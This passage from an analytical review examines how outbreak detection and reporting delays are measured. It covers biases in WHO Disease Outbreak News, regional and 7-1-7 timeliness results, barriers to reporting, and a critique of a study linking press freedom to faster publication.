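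Most of these missing events involved one patient, and the delay studies would have excluded them anyway. The small outbreaks among them still affect the trend, because finding more small outbreaks shortens the measured delay. An outbreak that dies out after three weeks can be caught in progress only within those three weeks. Consistent with this, *Delayed recognition of Ebola virus disease* found that across 17 outbreaks, the longer the virus had spread before anyone recognised it, the more people fell ill in total (rank correlation 0.77).

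Uganda set up a surveillance programme for viral haemorrhagic fevers in 2010. According to Glennon and colleagues, it has since detected more outbreaks, and their average size and time to confirmation have both fallen. Part of that fall may come from adding small outbreaks that the country used to miss, which would be an improvement in surveillance but would not mean that large outbreaks are detected sooner. More honest reporting of slow outbreaks raises the median delay, so a fall in the median alone could reflect either better surveillance or less honest reporting.

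### Onset dates that move backwards

Better investigation makes the delay in declaring an outbreak look longer because it uncovers earlier cases. The patient whose diagnosis reveals an Ebola outbreak, the index patient, is often not the first to have caught the disease. Investigators trace the infection back from the index patient to the primary case, the person infected by an animal. In the 17 outbreaks, a median of 44 days passed between the suspected infection of the primary case and the declaration of the outbreak. The delay would have looked much shorter if investigators had stopped at the index patient.

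Even 44 days may be an underestimate. *Early transmission and case fatality of Ebola virus at the index site* points out that investigators in remote places often reconstruct the early spread afterwards and can miss people who were only mildly ill.

If investigators trace outbreaks further back than they used to, the data understate any improvement in detection speed. Suppose health workers took 30 days to detect a typical outbreak in 1996 and 20 days in 2014. If the 1996 investigators missed the first ten days of spread and the 2014 investigators missed none, the measured delay is 20 days in both years, and the data show no improvement.

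### The end of the record

Kluberg's data also omit slowly reported outbreaks from 2014 that the WHO had not reported by the end of that year, which makes recent reporting look faster than it was. The yearly trend implies a median of about 41 days from onset to the first WHO report in 2014. If outbreaks began evenly through the year and the daily chance of a WHO report was constant, the WHO had not reported about one in six of the outbreaks from 2014 by the end of December.

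At about 13 usable outbreaks a year, that means two or three are missing. Their absence could noticeably lower the median for 2014 but could hardly produce a trend over 19 years. A researcher can avoid most of the problem by waiting to close the list until a year after the last outbreak began.

### Single cases and endemic diseases

Chan's and Kluberg's teams both left out single cases. In some of these, a hospital recognises a dangerous infection at once and isolates the patient, and no outbreak follows. Leaving them out removes some of the shortest delays, so the medians are probably too long. It may also hide progress, because as a country gets better at stopping infections after the first patient, more of its quick detections are left out of the data.

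Excluding endemic and seasonal diseases probably has the opposite effect, making the medians too short. A rise in a disease that is always present is harder to notice than the arrival of a new one, so this rule likely removes outbreaks that were detected slowly.

Including endemic diseases would require a different definition of onset, because a disease that is always present has no useful date of first symptoms. *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010* starts the delay on the day the number of cases crosses the outbreak threshold, or, for diseases where one case is enough to suspect an outbreak, when the first patient's symptoms begin. A delay counted from a threshold leaves out the weeks when cases were building up, so it should not be combined in one median with delays counted from the first patient's symptoms.

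### What the WHO chooses to publish

All these datasets start from Disease Outbreak News, and the WHO decides what goes into it. WHO staff explain the procedure in *Disseminating information on acute public health events globally* (Lata, Saad Duque and colleagues, 2024). The WHO generally first posts an event on a restricted website for national authorities. It then decides whether to publish a report, based partly on whether the country needs international help, whether the public is likely to be interested, and whether the event is already public.

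The last criterion is a problem for research on reporting delays because a government that keeps an outbreak out of the press also makes the WHO less likely to publish a report, and without a report the outbreak never enters the data. An outbreak can be missing even if the government notified the WHO because, as Weets and colleagues note, the WHO sometimes keeps a notification confidential at the state's request.

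But the WHO cannot always have waited for an outbreak to become public before reporting it. Kluberg and colleagues found that the WHO's own report was the first public notice in 33 percent of cases. For those outbreaks, the measured delay depends partly on how long the WHO takes to prepare its report. Its first Disease Outbreak News report, on cholera in Burundi in January 1996, was a single paragraph. A report now has seven sections and goes through internal review, and Lata and colleagues acknowledge that gathering information from the people handling an outbreak can delay publication. Longer preparation would make countries look slower even if they told the WHO as promptly as before.

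The WHO has also changed which outbreaks it reports. *The World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News* (Carlson, Boyce and colleagues, 2023), which catalogues the WHO's reports from 1996 to 2019, found that after 2014 the reports on influenza A dealt almost entirely with China. The reports did not cover a 2015 H1N1 influenza epidemic in India with more than 30,000 cases, or one in Iran in 2019 that put more than 4,000 people in hospital.

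Weets and colleagues found influenza reports from many countries between 2020 and 2023, but only three from China, down from 218 in the earlier period. They suggest that COVID-19 may have made other flu-like illnesses harder to tell apart. The record alone cannot show whether China had fewer outbreaks, recognised fewer, or disclosed fewer. Detection was fastest in the Western Pacific up to 2014, so losing Chinese outbreaks from the data could raise the worldwide median time to detection even if no country became slower.

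Disease Outbreak News covered the COVID-19 pandemic unevenly. The WHO published its first report on 5 January 2020, six days after a ProMED post, and later reported the Alpha and Beta variants. It published none on Omicron, which spread faster than any earlier variant. The WHO published 14 reports on mpox up to the end of 2023, 13 of them before it declared an international emergency in July 2022. By then it had already moved its regular updates elsewhere. Weets and colleagues advise caution in using Disease Outbreak News as a global history of outbreaks. Such changes in coverage could skew the results of a longer series of delays in either direction.

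### The claim that the errors were stable

Kluberg and colleagues respond to doubts about their estimated dates by arguing that the "degree of misclassification" was stable over time and so should barely bias the hazard ratios.

The reply works for errors that are the same every year. Cox regression uses only the order of the delays, so adding ten days to every delay, or doubling all of them, gives exactly the same hazard ratio. Random errors are a bigger problem because they change the order, which usually pulls the ratio towards 1 and hides part of a real trend.

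Carlson and colleagues found a report on avian influenza in Vietnam, dated 11 January 2009, that describes a patient falling ill on 28 January. Researchers can spot an error like this because it produces a negative delay. A mistake of the same size in the other direction would look like an ordinary reporting delay and stay in the data.

Similarly, excluding single cases and endemic diseases should affect the medians more than the trend, because the researchers applied the same rules throughout. This assumes that the share of outbreaks they removed did not change much.

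The reply does not cover onset dates that are revised to earlier dates, because that error changes as investigations improve. It also does not address hidden or unnoticed outbreaks, slowly reported outbreaks missing from the last year of data, or the WHO's choice of what to publish. Accurate dates for the listed outbreaks cannot make up for outbreaks missing from the list. Carlson and colleagues suggest matching Disease Outbreak News with an independent record of outbreaks. This would at least show which known outbreaks the WHO left out, and whether they took longer to become known than the ones it published.

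## Surveillance capacity and the time to detection

Between 1996 and 2014, the median time to detect an outbreak was 27 days in Africa and 5 days in the Western Pacific. This 22-day gap is slightly larger than the worldwide improvement over the same years, which was about 20 days, estimated from the yearly trend. Differences in countries' surveillance capacity are the usual explanation and probably account for much of the gap, but capacity is hard to measure, so researchers have often had to use proxies.

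Surveillance capacity is a health system's ability to notice an outbreak and report it. This takes staff who recognise an unusual illness, laboratories that can identify its cause, and working channels to whoever has to act. The Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a voluntary outside review of a country's preparedness, covers these abilities under the headings of laboratories, surveillance, reporting and workforce (Sodjinou, Ayelo and colleagues, 2022, *Main challenges of the detection in the context of global health security*).

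Surveillance capacity is different from both national wealth and willingness to report. Money helps pay for laboratories and epidemiologists, but a rich country can neglect them, and a poor one can run a good weekly reporting system for a few dangerous diseases. A provincial health office may have a trained epidemiologist and a working laboratory and still not report an outbreak because its director fears blame. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, call capacity the means to report and willingness the will to report.

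### Regions and development

Kluberg and colleagues calculated median delays for each WHO region from their 347 outbreaks.

| WHO region | Outbreaks with a detection date | Median days to detection (95% interval) | Median days to public communication (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 175 | 27 (20 to 31.5) | 43 (32 to 51) |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 39 | 26 (6 to 41) | 39 (18 to 56.5) |
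| Europe | 25 | 20 (7 to 33) | 31 (18 to 77) |
| Americas | 31 | 18 (12 to 29) | 23 (18 to 33) |
| South-East Asia | 24 | 13 (5 to 30) | 15 (11 to 36) |
| Western Pacific | 47 | 5 (4 to 7.3) | 19 (12.5 to 31.5) |

The median time to detection was 22 days longer in Africa than in the Western Pacific, and the median time to publication was 24 days longer. Most of Africa's lag in publication therefore seems to arise before detection. Differences between medians are only a rough guide, but these suggest that faster detection would help African countries more than faster announcements.

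The 5-day figure for the Western Pacific is probably too low. The region includes Vietnam, China and Cambodia, which had many of the human cases of H5 influenza, and counting a hospital stay as detection shortens the measured delay in such outbreaks. Measured by publication date, which this rule does not affect, the Western Pacific was no faster than South-East Asia.

Europe's figures suggest that a region's wealth is not a reliable measure of its surveillance capacity. Europe includes many of the world's richest countries, yet its median detection delay was 20 days, the same as the worldwide median. Part of the reason may be that Disease Outbreak News yielded only 25 usable European outbreaks in 19 years. These would be unusually difficult ones if outbreaks that a European health service found and stopped quickly never came to the WHO's attention. The interval for Europe's median is also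 wide enough to include 7 days.

Kluberg and colleagues also grouped outbreaks by how much the country's Human Development Index (HDI) changed between 1990 and 2013. This United Nations index combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per head.

| Change in HDI rank | Outbreaks with a detection date | Median days to detection | Median days to public communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most improvement | 49 | 5 | 20 |
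| High-intermediate | 43 | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| Low-intermediate | 60 | 21 | 23 |
| Most decline | 120 | 26 | 48 |

Detection was slower in each successive group, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem that development speeds detection, because the groups reflect a country's change in rank, whatever level it started from. A poor country that climbed would be in the top row, above a rich one that slipped. Judging by the published ranges, even the group with the most improvement includes countries that lost two places, presumably because the index ranked more countries in 2013 than in 1990. The change in rank was also unknown for 21 percent of outbreaks.

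The comparison by development may largely repeat the one between regions. The medians in the top row, 5 and 20 days, are almost the same as those for the Western Pacific, and the medians in the bottom row are close to Africa's. If the top group consists mostly of outbreaks in China and its neighbours, the two tables describe much the same outbreaks. Kluberg and colleagues analysed region and development separately, so their results cannot show whether development matters within a region.

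In the countries that fell furthest, the daily chance of detecting an outbreak rose by about 5 percent a year, but the daily chance of making one public did not rise (yearly hazard ratio 1.00, 95 percent interval 0.97 to 1.03). Outbreaks there were detected earlier but made public no sooner, so better surveillance evidently does not guarantee earlier publication.

### Fragile states

*Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010* covers countries with very weak institutions and low capacity, including Afghanistan, Chad, Haiti and Somalia. Each met the World Bank's definition of fragility in at least ten of those eleven years. The reviewers screened 2,634 abstracts and found usable reports on 38 outbreaks. They could work out the time from onset to detection for 16 of these, and the median was 29 days.

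That is only two days more than Kluberg's median for Africa, but the definitions differ. In the fragile-states review, an outbreak counts as detected when a report reaches the highest appropriate authority. This usually happens after the first medical visit, so it lengthens the measured delay. For endemic diseases, the review starts counting later, which shortens the delay. It is not known which effect is larger.

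In southern Sudan in 2003, Médecins Sans Frontières raised the alarm about a malaria outbreak after about seven days. It collected and analysed reports every week, and its clinics had a steady supply of free medicine, which gave patients a reason to come. In Chad in 2005, a measles surveillance system existed, but nobody was analysing the data. A visiting vaccination officer noticed the outbreak in the clinics' reports. In South Kordofan, Sudan, in 2005, health officers reported jaundice cases promptly, but their superiors took the disease for dengue and did not at first pursue laboratory tests. Yellow fever was confirmed more than a month after the first notification.

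The reviewers knew how the alarm was raised for 35 outbreaks. Analysis of surveillance data revealed ten, and health workers reported another ten through a surveillance system. The remaining 15 came to light informally, for example through a United Nations radio operator in Afghanistan, or Red Cross volunteers in the Republic of the Congo who passed on a rumour of four suspicious deaths. A country's formal system can therefore be a poor guide to how it learns of outbreaks.

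Twenty of the 58 reports on these outbreaks came from the WHO and 14 from Médecins Sans Frontières. Outbreaks in places that no outside organisation reached are probably missing, so the typical delay in fragile states was probably longer than 29 days. One influenza outbreak in a rebel-held district of the Democratic Republic of the Congo went unreported for 80 days, until a local aid group raised the alarm.

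### The African Region, 2017–2019

More recent African figures look much better. In *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region*, Impouma, Roelens and colleagues (2020) analysed 296 outbreaks in 41 of the region's 47 countries. They counted an outbreak as detected on the day national authorities learned of it, and as notified on the day the country told the WHO.

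| Year the outbreak began | Median days from onset to detection | Median days from detection to notification of the WHO |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 14 | 1 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 |
| 2019 | 4 | 4 |

The daily chance of detecting an outbreak was 2.59 times as high in 2019 as in 2017 (95 percent interval 1.71 to 3.94), with disease, subregion, income and several other factors held constant. But the daily chance that a country would notify the WHO of a detected outbreak fell to 0.40 times its earlier level (0.25 to 0.64). Impouma and colleagues suggest that the WHO's Health Emergencies Programme, founded in 2016, and donors' support for national surveillance may have contributed to the faster detection.

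Earlier detection, rather than greater government secrecy, may explain the slower notification. National authorities who hear of an outbreak after four days have fewer cases and laboratory results to go on than those who hear after two weeks, and may need longer to confirm the report. Notification took only three days longer, while detection took ten days less, so the WHO probably still heard of outbreaks sooner in 2019.

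Missing dates make the trend less certain than the hazard ratios suggest. The share of outbreaks with usable detection dates fell from 73 percent in 2017 to 54 percent in 2019, when 47 of 87 had them. If the other 40 had all been detected slowly, the true median for 2019 would have been at least 11 days instead of 4. That is an extreme assumption, but officials may well find it harder to date an outbreak that went unnoticed for months. The data also omit outbreaks from late 2019 that nobody reported until 2020, which makes detection in 2019 look faster.

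Differences between diseases were larger than differences between years.

| Disease group | Median days to detection (middle half of outbreaks) | Median days to notification of the WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Food- and waterborne | 2 (0 to 7) | 3 |
| Vector-borne | 7 (1 to 24) | 3 |
| Viral haemorrhagic fevers | 9 (6 to 17) | 1 |
| Other | 11 (4 to 18) | 5 |
| Vaccine-preventable | 28 (8 to 50) | 2 |

Much of the difference in detection time between disease groups comes from the rules for declaring an outbreak. One confirmed case of cholera is enough, and cholera made up most of the food- and waterborne group. For measles and most other vaccine-preventable diseases, health offices wait until several cases have accumulated, and they usually learn of them from weekly reports. Impouma and colleagues counted from the first patient's symptoms, so the 28 days include the time before enough people were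 ill to meet the rules for an outbreak. A country with a lot of cholera will therefore appear to detect outbreaks faster than a neighbour with a lot of measles, even if their clinics and laboratories are equally good.

National income made no visible difference. The median time to detection was 9 days in low-income countries and 8 in the rest, with an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.01 (0.68 to 1.52). Health spending had no clear effect either (hazard ratio 1.11, 0.75 to 1.65). The intervals are wide enough to hide a sizeable effect, and spending was measured as a share of national income, which is a poor guide to the sum available for surveillance. Still, the result fits the view that the capacity to detect outbreaks depends on specific arrangements, such as who reports what to whom, and that general prosperity is a poor measure of it.

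### The 7-1-7 target

Thomas Frieden and colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target for outbreak detection and response in *The Lancet* in 2021. Under the target, health workers should detect every suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence and notify the responsible authority within one day, and the early response should be complete within another seven days. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) reports that the WHO has included the target in its work programme for 2025–2028. About 20 countries belong to the 7-1-7 Alliance, which Resolve to Save Lives set up to help governments use the target.

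| Interval | Starts | Ends | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | When the outbreak emerges | When anyone first records it in any system, on paper or electronically | 7 days |
| Notification | At detection | When the public health authority responsible for action first receives a report | 1 day |
| Early response | At notification | When the last applicable early action is complete | 7 days |

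For a disease that is not normally present, the date of emergence is the day the first known patient fell ill. For an endemic disease, it is the day the number of cases rose above a set baseline. For other events, such as food poisoning, it is the day the event first met the country's criteria for reporting. The early response consists of up to seven actions, including sending an investigation team, confirming the cause in a laboratory, treating patients safely and informing the public.

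Staff also record what slowed or helped each step. They describe each problem in their own words and assign it to one of 36 categories of "bottleneck", such as delayed transport of samples or low suspicion among health workers. In the Thai region that first tried the method, a review found that aid workers in a camp had reported a diarrhoea outbreak through the wrong channel, and the authorities then introduced rules for sharing such information. This is probably the best use of the target, because the remedy followed directly from one dated and documented delay.

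### Results from individual countries

The first test of the 7-1-7 target covered 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Later national studies covered more events. Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, assessed 134 events in Liberia from January 2024 to June 2025. They also report the results of the five-country test and of another study of 42 events in Uganda. Mom, Seng and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*, assessed 58 events in Cambodia from January 2023 to July 2025. The largest study, by Watakulsin and colleagues, covered 1,435 events in Thailand from January 2024 to June 2025.

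| Country or study | Events with all dates | Detected in time | Notified in time | Response in time | Met all three targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Uganda | 42 | 52% | 74% | 45% | 24% |
| Liberia | 134 | 72% | 98% | 59% | 43% |
| Cambodia | 58 | 62% | 88% | 86% | 48% |
| Thailand | 827 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

For Thailand, the percentages for each step use every event with dates for that step, so they rest on between 860 and 1,299 events.

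The last column depends heavily on which events had complete dates. Thailand's 50 percent is 410 of the 827 events with complete dates, but the country had 1,435 events in all, so only 29 percent are known to have met the full target. Cambodia had complete dates for 58 of its 134 events, and the 28 that met the target are 21 percent of the total. Liberia left out only four of its 138 events, so its share hardly changes, at 42 percent. On this stricter count, Liberia's share is well above those of both Asian countries. This ranking is no more reliable than the original one, since many of the events without complete dates may have met the target, but the change shows that the differences in the table should be given little weight.

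The mix of events matters just as much. All 12 foodborne events in Cambodia met the full target, and without them the share of the country's events that met it drops from 48 to 35 percent. Food poisoning is easy to detect quickly because people fall ill together soon after a meal. None of the six mpox events in Cambodia met the detection target, whereas 61 of 82 did in Liberia. Liberian health workers saw far more mpox, which probably made them quicker to suspect it. Jetoh and colleagues think that mpox's visible skin lesions make it easier to find, but this cannot fully explain the difference because the lesions are just as visible in Cambodia.

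Results from Thai hotels were poor. Only seven of the 39 events there had complete dates, and Watakulsin and colleagues state that none met the full target, although their results table lists one that did. Most of the poor results came from Legionnaires' disease, a pneumonia that people catch from contaminated water systems. Doctors usually test for more common infections first, and a tourist may have left the area before anyone finds the cause. More laboratory equipment might not shorten this delay much, because a doctor must first think to order the test.

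Records of bottlenecks in the three countries also link slow detection to patients and communities. Of the 597 detection problems recorded in Thailand, 227 involved patients who waited before seeking care, while 64 were laboratory problems of any kind. Cambodian staff most often named late care-seeking, low suspicion among private health workers, and villagers not reporting sick or dead poultry. In Liberia, community distrust and poor communication with the public ranked alongside low awareness among health workers. Shortages of money, fuel and motorbikes there mainly affected the response.

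These records show what staff thought went wrong, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect on the delay. In Liberia, staff recorded 331 bottlenecks where targets were met and 211 where they were missed. Only low community knowledge was clearly more common where targets were missed, making up 22 percent of the problems recorded for late detections and 9 percent of those for timely ones. The other problems may be real without explaining why some detections were slower than others.

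### Why the 7-1-7 figures look so short

The median time to detection under 7-1-7 was 6 days in Liberia, 6 in Cambodia and less than a day in Thailand. These figures are much lower than Kluberg's worldwide median of 20 days, but they do not show that detection has become much faster since 2014, because the two sets of studies measured different things.

Measured detection delays differ partly because studies count from different starting dates. Suppose the first patient in an outbreak of an endemic disease falls ill on 1 March, cases pass the baseline on 21 March, and a clinic records the outbreak on 25 March. The detection delay is 24 days counted from the first symptoms, but 4 days under 7-1-7, which counts from the day cases pass the baseline. For vaccine-preventable diseases, Impouma and colleagues counted from the first patient and found a median of 28 days, while the Liberian median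 under 7-1-7 was 6 days. Liberia may also have been faster than the region as a whole, but a large part of the difference probably comes from the definition.

The studies also cover different events. Kluberg and colleagues excluded single cases, endemic diseases and foodborne outbreaks, all of which the 7-1-7 studies include. In Thailand, 66 percent of the events were single cases. Kluberg's study also included only outbreaks in the WHO's public record, and many of the Thai events were too small or routine to appear there. Finally, the notification target, like the treaty's deadlines, covers reports to authorities but not public communication.

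Even within the 7-1-7 system, the way dates are defined can make delays misleading. The slowest detection in Cambodia, for a rabies event, took 149 days. Cambodia counts the delay for rabies from when a patient comes to a clinic with a dog bite, and the disease often takes weeks or months to develop, so most of the delay may have been incubation. In Thailand, the detection date for extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis is the day a patient tests positive for any kind of tuberculosis. Notification has to wait another 3 to 12 weeks for the cultures that reveal the resistance, so an official can miss the one-day target by two months despite reporting the result immediately.

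Self-reporting probably makes health services look faster than they are. The people who enter the dates work for those services, and the three national studies come largely from staff of the same ministries and institutes. Choosing a date often takes judgement. Thai officers said they were sometimes unsure whether to use the day a patient fell ill or the day the patient came to hospital. If only one of those dates meets the target, an officer has a reason to choose it. None of the three studies reports any manipulation, and in Thailand eight trained consultants checked the data for every event. But they could not check dates that nobody had recorded, and dates are probably missing most often where the response was disorganised.

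An outbreak detected after 8 days and one detected after 80 both miss the target, so a country can raise its score by speeding up the near misses while its worst delays get longer. It can also raise the score by recording more outbreaks of food poisoning. The median and the longest delays for each disease are therefore more useful than the share of events that met the target. The figures are most reliable when they cover the same disease in one country over several years under unchanged rules. Jetoh and colleagues estimate that Liberia would need another two to three years of data to reliably detect differences of one or two days.

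### Preparedness scores

After 2005, governments rated their own progress towards the capacities required by the WHO's revised International Health Regulations, and critics questioned how objective these ratings were. The Joint External Evaluation began in 2016 as one remedy. It scores 19 technical areas, four of which concern detection, from 1 to 5.

Sodjinou and colleagues reviewed 96 of these evaluations, published between 2016 and 2019, and counted 3,352 weaknesses in the four areas, about a third of them in laboratories and another third in surveillance. Of the 94 countries outside the Americas, 63 percent lacked enough specialists in epidemiology, laboratory work or animal health, and 62 percent had no electronic reporting system or used one too little. The evaluators criticised only 12 percent for being unable to identify and report an international emergency to the WHO within 24 hours.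 The weaknesses were therefore mostly in detection, which comes before the treaty's deadlines start.

Sodjinou and colleagues did not test whether countries with better scores detect outbreaks sooner, and the question remains open. A crude comparison with Kluberg's regional medians does not suggest that they do. The evaluations listed about 60 weaknesses per country in South-East Asia, the most of any region, and about 19 in Europe, the fewest, yet the median detection delay was 13 days in South-East Asia and 20 in Europe. This comparison is weak because the delays are older than the evaluations, the regions contain very different countries, and a long list of weaknesses may only mean that the evaluators were thorough. Settling the question would require comparing individual countries' scores with their later detection delays for the same disease.

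One reason to expect only a modest relationship is that the scores describe a country's institutions, and an institution can exist without doing its job, as the Chadian measles system shows. Another is that the scores largely leave out the causes of slow detection that Thai and Cambodian staff named most often, such as patients who wait at home or go to a private clinic that doesn't report cases.

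### Barriers that equipment does not remove

Talwar and colleagues asked field epidemiologists what prevents outbreak reports from moving up the system. Between November 2023 and August 2024, they surveyed 56 trainees and graduates of epidemiology training programmes who worked in 19 countries and territories, most of them in the Asia-Pacific region, and interviewed 16 of them. Half said that a shortage of staff had a high impact on reporting, 48 percent said the same of a lack of laboratory resources, and nearly as many said so of other kinds of barriers.

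| Barrier | Respondents who saw a high impact |
|---|---|
| Too few staff to report | 50% |
| Lack of laboratory resources | 48% |
| Fear of punishment or blame | 43% |
| Lack of government interest in reporting | 41% |
| Pressure not to report | 39% |
| Lack of authority to report | 36% |

The order of these barriers is only weakly supported, because staff shortages and fear of blame are four people apart and the respondents were volunteers invited by their training programmes. The survey also recorded opinions, so it cannot show how many days of delay each barrier causes. It does show that people who do this work commonly see fear and pressure as serious obstacles, about as often as they see a lack of equipment as one.

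According to the interviews, some local staff are reluctant to report an outbreak because they see it as evidence of their own failure and expect their superiors to see it that way too. Others prefer to control the outbreak first and report it afterwards. One interviewee described sending the letter to the WHO a week or two later, once the response was under way. Local politicians may also worry about tourism and trade. More training and better software would help staff who do not know what to report, but would do little for those who have been told not to report. Of the respondents, 71 percent thought training had a high impact, 59 percent thought encouragement from senior officials did, and only 20 percent thought punishing people who fail to report did.

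One interviewee described a hospital that reported chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease unusual in that area, to the provincial health office. The province would not pass the report on, because officials thought that such a disease should not occur there and that the head of the provincial hospital would be in trouble. Under Impouma's definition, this outbreak would count as undetected until the national authorities heard of it, and the delay would look like poor surveillance. Under 7-1-7, detection would date from the hospital's first record, and if the province counted as the responsible authority, notification would be on time as well. Depending on the definition, the measured detection delay can therefore include or exclude time lost because officials were unwilling to report.

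## Press freedom and reporting speed

A free press could shorten reporting delays in two ways. Journalists may publish news of an outbreak before officials do, even when a provincial office has withheld a hospital's report from the ministry, and officials who expect the news to get out have less reason to withhold it. Outbreaks tend to become public sooner in countries with a freer press, but the direct evidence comes mainly from one study. The association it found is modest, and other differences between countries could explain part of it.

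### A daily chance of publication

McAlarnen, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, started from the 398 outbreaks that Chan and colleagues collected for 1996–2009. They removed 52 without a firm diagnosis, 27 for which they lacked country data, and one on the island of Réunion, because France's national figures describe the island poorly. For the remaining 318, they counted the days from the "first record" of the outbreak to the first public report.

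They assumed that an unpublished outbreak has the same chance p of becoming public on each day. The probability that it becomes public after exactly y days is then

Pr(Y = y) = p(1 − p)^y

because it has to stay unpublished y times in a row and then come out. The expected delay is (1 − p)/p. A daily chance of 3 percent gives an expected delay of about 32 days, and a daily chance of 50 percent gives one day.

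The daily chance differs between outbreaks according to

p = e^z / (1 + e^z), where z = β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 + …

Each x is a characteristic of the country or the disease, and the regression estimates its coefficient β. Under this formula the expected delay is e^(−z), so a one-point change in any x changes the expected delay by a fixed percentage.

McAlarnen and colleagues tried five factors:

- press freedom, scored by the American organisation Freedom House from 0 (freest) to 100, where countries up to 30 count as free and those above 60 as not free
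- internet users per 100 people
- health spending per head, adjusted for differences in prices
- mobile phone subscriptions per 100 people
- host type, meaning whether the pathogen infects only humans or also spreads from animals

Each of the five factors can be included or left out, which gives 2^5 = 32 possible models. McAlarnen and colleagues chose between them using the Akaike information criterion, AIC = 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of estimated parameters and ln L, the log-likelihood, is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed delays. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit. A lower AIC is better, and an extra factor lowers it only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1.

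| Factors in the model | Log-likelihood | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1093.43 | 2188.87 |
| Press freedom | −1087.30 | 2178.60 |
| Internet use | −1085.52 | 2175.05 |
| Press freedom, internet use | −1082.08 | 2170.16 |
| All except press freedom | −1082.77 | 2175.54 |
| All except host type (best AIC) | −1076.45 | 2162.90 |
| All five | −1076.26 | 2164.52 |

Press freedom alone raises the log-likelihood by 6.13, which makes the observed delays about 460 times (e^6.13) as probable as in a model with no factors. If the model already includes internet use, adding press freedom raises the log-likelihood by only 3.44, a factor of about 31. Nearly half of what press freedom seems to explain overlaps with internet use, since countries with a free press also tended to have more people online. The remaining improvement is still enough to justify including press freedom. The best model without it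 has an AIC 10.6 higher than the best model overall, which McAlarnen and colleagues count as strong evidence.

McAlarnen and colleagues publish no coefficients, and a good fit does not by itself mean a large effect, but the log-likelihoods allow a rough estimate of the effect's size. In a model of this kind, adding one factor raises the log-likelihood by approximately ½ × n × (1 − p) × (βs)², where n is the number of outbreaks, β is the factor's coefficient and s is its standard deviation. A gain of 6.13 with 318 outbreaks gives βs ≈ 0.2. A country whose press is one standard deviation freer than average would have an expected delay about 18 percent shorter, for example 9 days instead of 11. With internet use held constant, the expected delay would be about 14 percent shorter for a country whose press is one standard deviation freer than its internet use would predict.

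McAlarnen and colleagues' headline result for the internet is much larger. They estimate that the expected delay falls from more than a month in countries without internet users to one day where 75 of every 100 people are online. This is hard to believe, because the average delay in their data was about 11 days, and more than half of the outbreaks in the parent dataset were in Africa, where few people used the internet in those years. If countries without the internet took more than a month, the average should have been much higher. The contrast may come from changing internet use while holding health spending and phones fixed, which produces combinations that no real country has.

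### What the "first record" is

McAlarnen and colleagues say they measure delay from the first record of an outbreak's onset, but their figures suggest a later starting point, probably detection.

The average delay can be calculated from the log-likelihood of the model without any factors, which is −1093.43. This value depends only on the number of outbreaks (318) and their mean delay, m. The formula is ln L = 318 × [ln p + m ln(1 − p)], where p is the daily chance of reporting, best estimated as 1/(1 + m). Solving it gives p ≈ 0.084 and a mean delay of about 11 days. This mean holds even if the daily chance was not constant.

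A mean of 11 days does not fit with the median of 32 days from onset to publication that Chan and colleagues found in the same data. If half of all delays last at least 32 days, the mean can't be below 16, and it would be about 46 if the chance of publication were the same every day. The 80 outbreaks that McAlarnen and colleagues left out can't plausibly account for the difference.

Only 281 of the 398 outbreaks had a known onset date, so at least 37 of the 318 delays must have been measured from some other date. McAlarnen and colleagues dropped no outbreak for lack of an onset date. If their exclusions affected dated and undated outbreaks equally, over 90 of the delays were measured from another date.

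Both oddities disappear if the first record is the date of detection. Of the 347 outbreaks that Kluberg and colleagues studied, 342 have a detection date. Chan's medians for detection and publication, 23 and 32 days, are 9 days apart, which is roughly consistent with a mean interval of 11 days.

On this reading, the study is narrower than the paper suggests, because it can't show that countries with a free press notice outbreaks sooner. But it is more relevant in one respect, because it covers the interval from detection to publication, where press freedom ought to matter most.

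The interval between detecting an outbreak and reporting it is set to zero when no separate record of detection exists. This makes a secretive ministry look prompt, so the association between press freedom and faster reporting looks weaker than it is. But an outbreak may also get a zero because the earliest record anyone can find is a newspaper story, which probably happens more often where newspapers are free to print such stories. That makes the association look stronger than it is. The published figures do not show which error is larger.

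### Other doubts about the association

In the best model, higher health spending and more mobile phones are associated with longer delays. McAlarnen and colleagues call this unintuitive and attribute it to wide phone coverage in outbreak-prone countries such as Vietnam, Mexico and China, and to outbreaks in countries that spend heavily on health, including legionellosis in Norway in 2001 and West Nile virus in the United States.

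The unexpected sign on health spending, which links higher spending to slower reporting, also affects the result for press freedom. Health spending adds only 0.36 to a model that contains internet use alone, but 3.11 if the model also includes press freedom. Apparently some rich countries with a free press and many internet users took longer to publish than those two factors would predict, and the health spending term corrects for this. That correction makes press freedom look more important, adding 6.51 to a model that already contains the other four factors, nearly twice the 3.44 it adds to internet use alone. The smaller figure is safer because it does not depend on the assumption that health spending slows reporting.

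At least one of the published fits must also be wrong. The log-likelihood is −1083.76 for the model with internet use and phones, but it drops to −1084.84 when health spending is added. Adding a factor can never worsen a model's best fit, because the new β could be set to zero. The error does not affect the comparisons above, but it suggests that nobody checked the table closely.

The assumption of a constant daily chance probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. With a mean of 11 days, it implies a standard deviation of about 11.5 days. Real delays are likely to vary more, because many outbreaks become public immediately and a few take months. If the true variance were four times as large, the gain of 3.44 would shrink to about 0.86, which is too little to justify including press freedom. McAlarnen and colleagues do not report the variance, so this is only a possibility. A negative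 binomial model, which Mondor and colleagues had used on the same outbreaks two years earlier, would have allowed for any extra variation.

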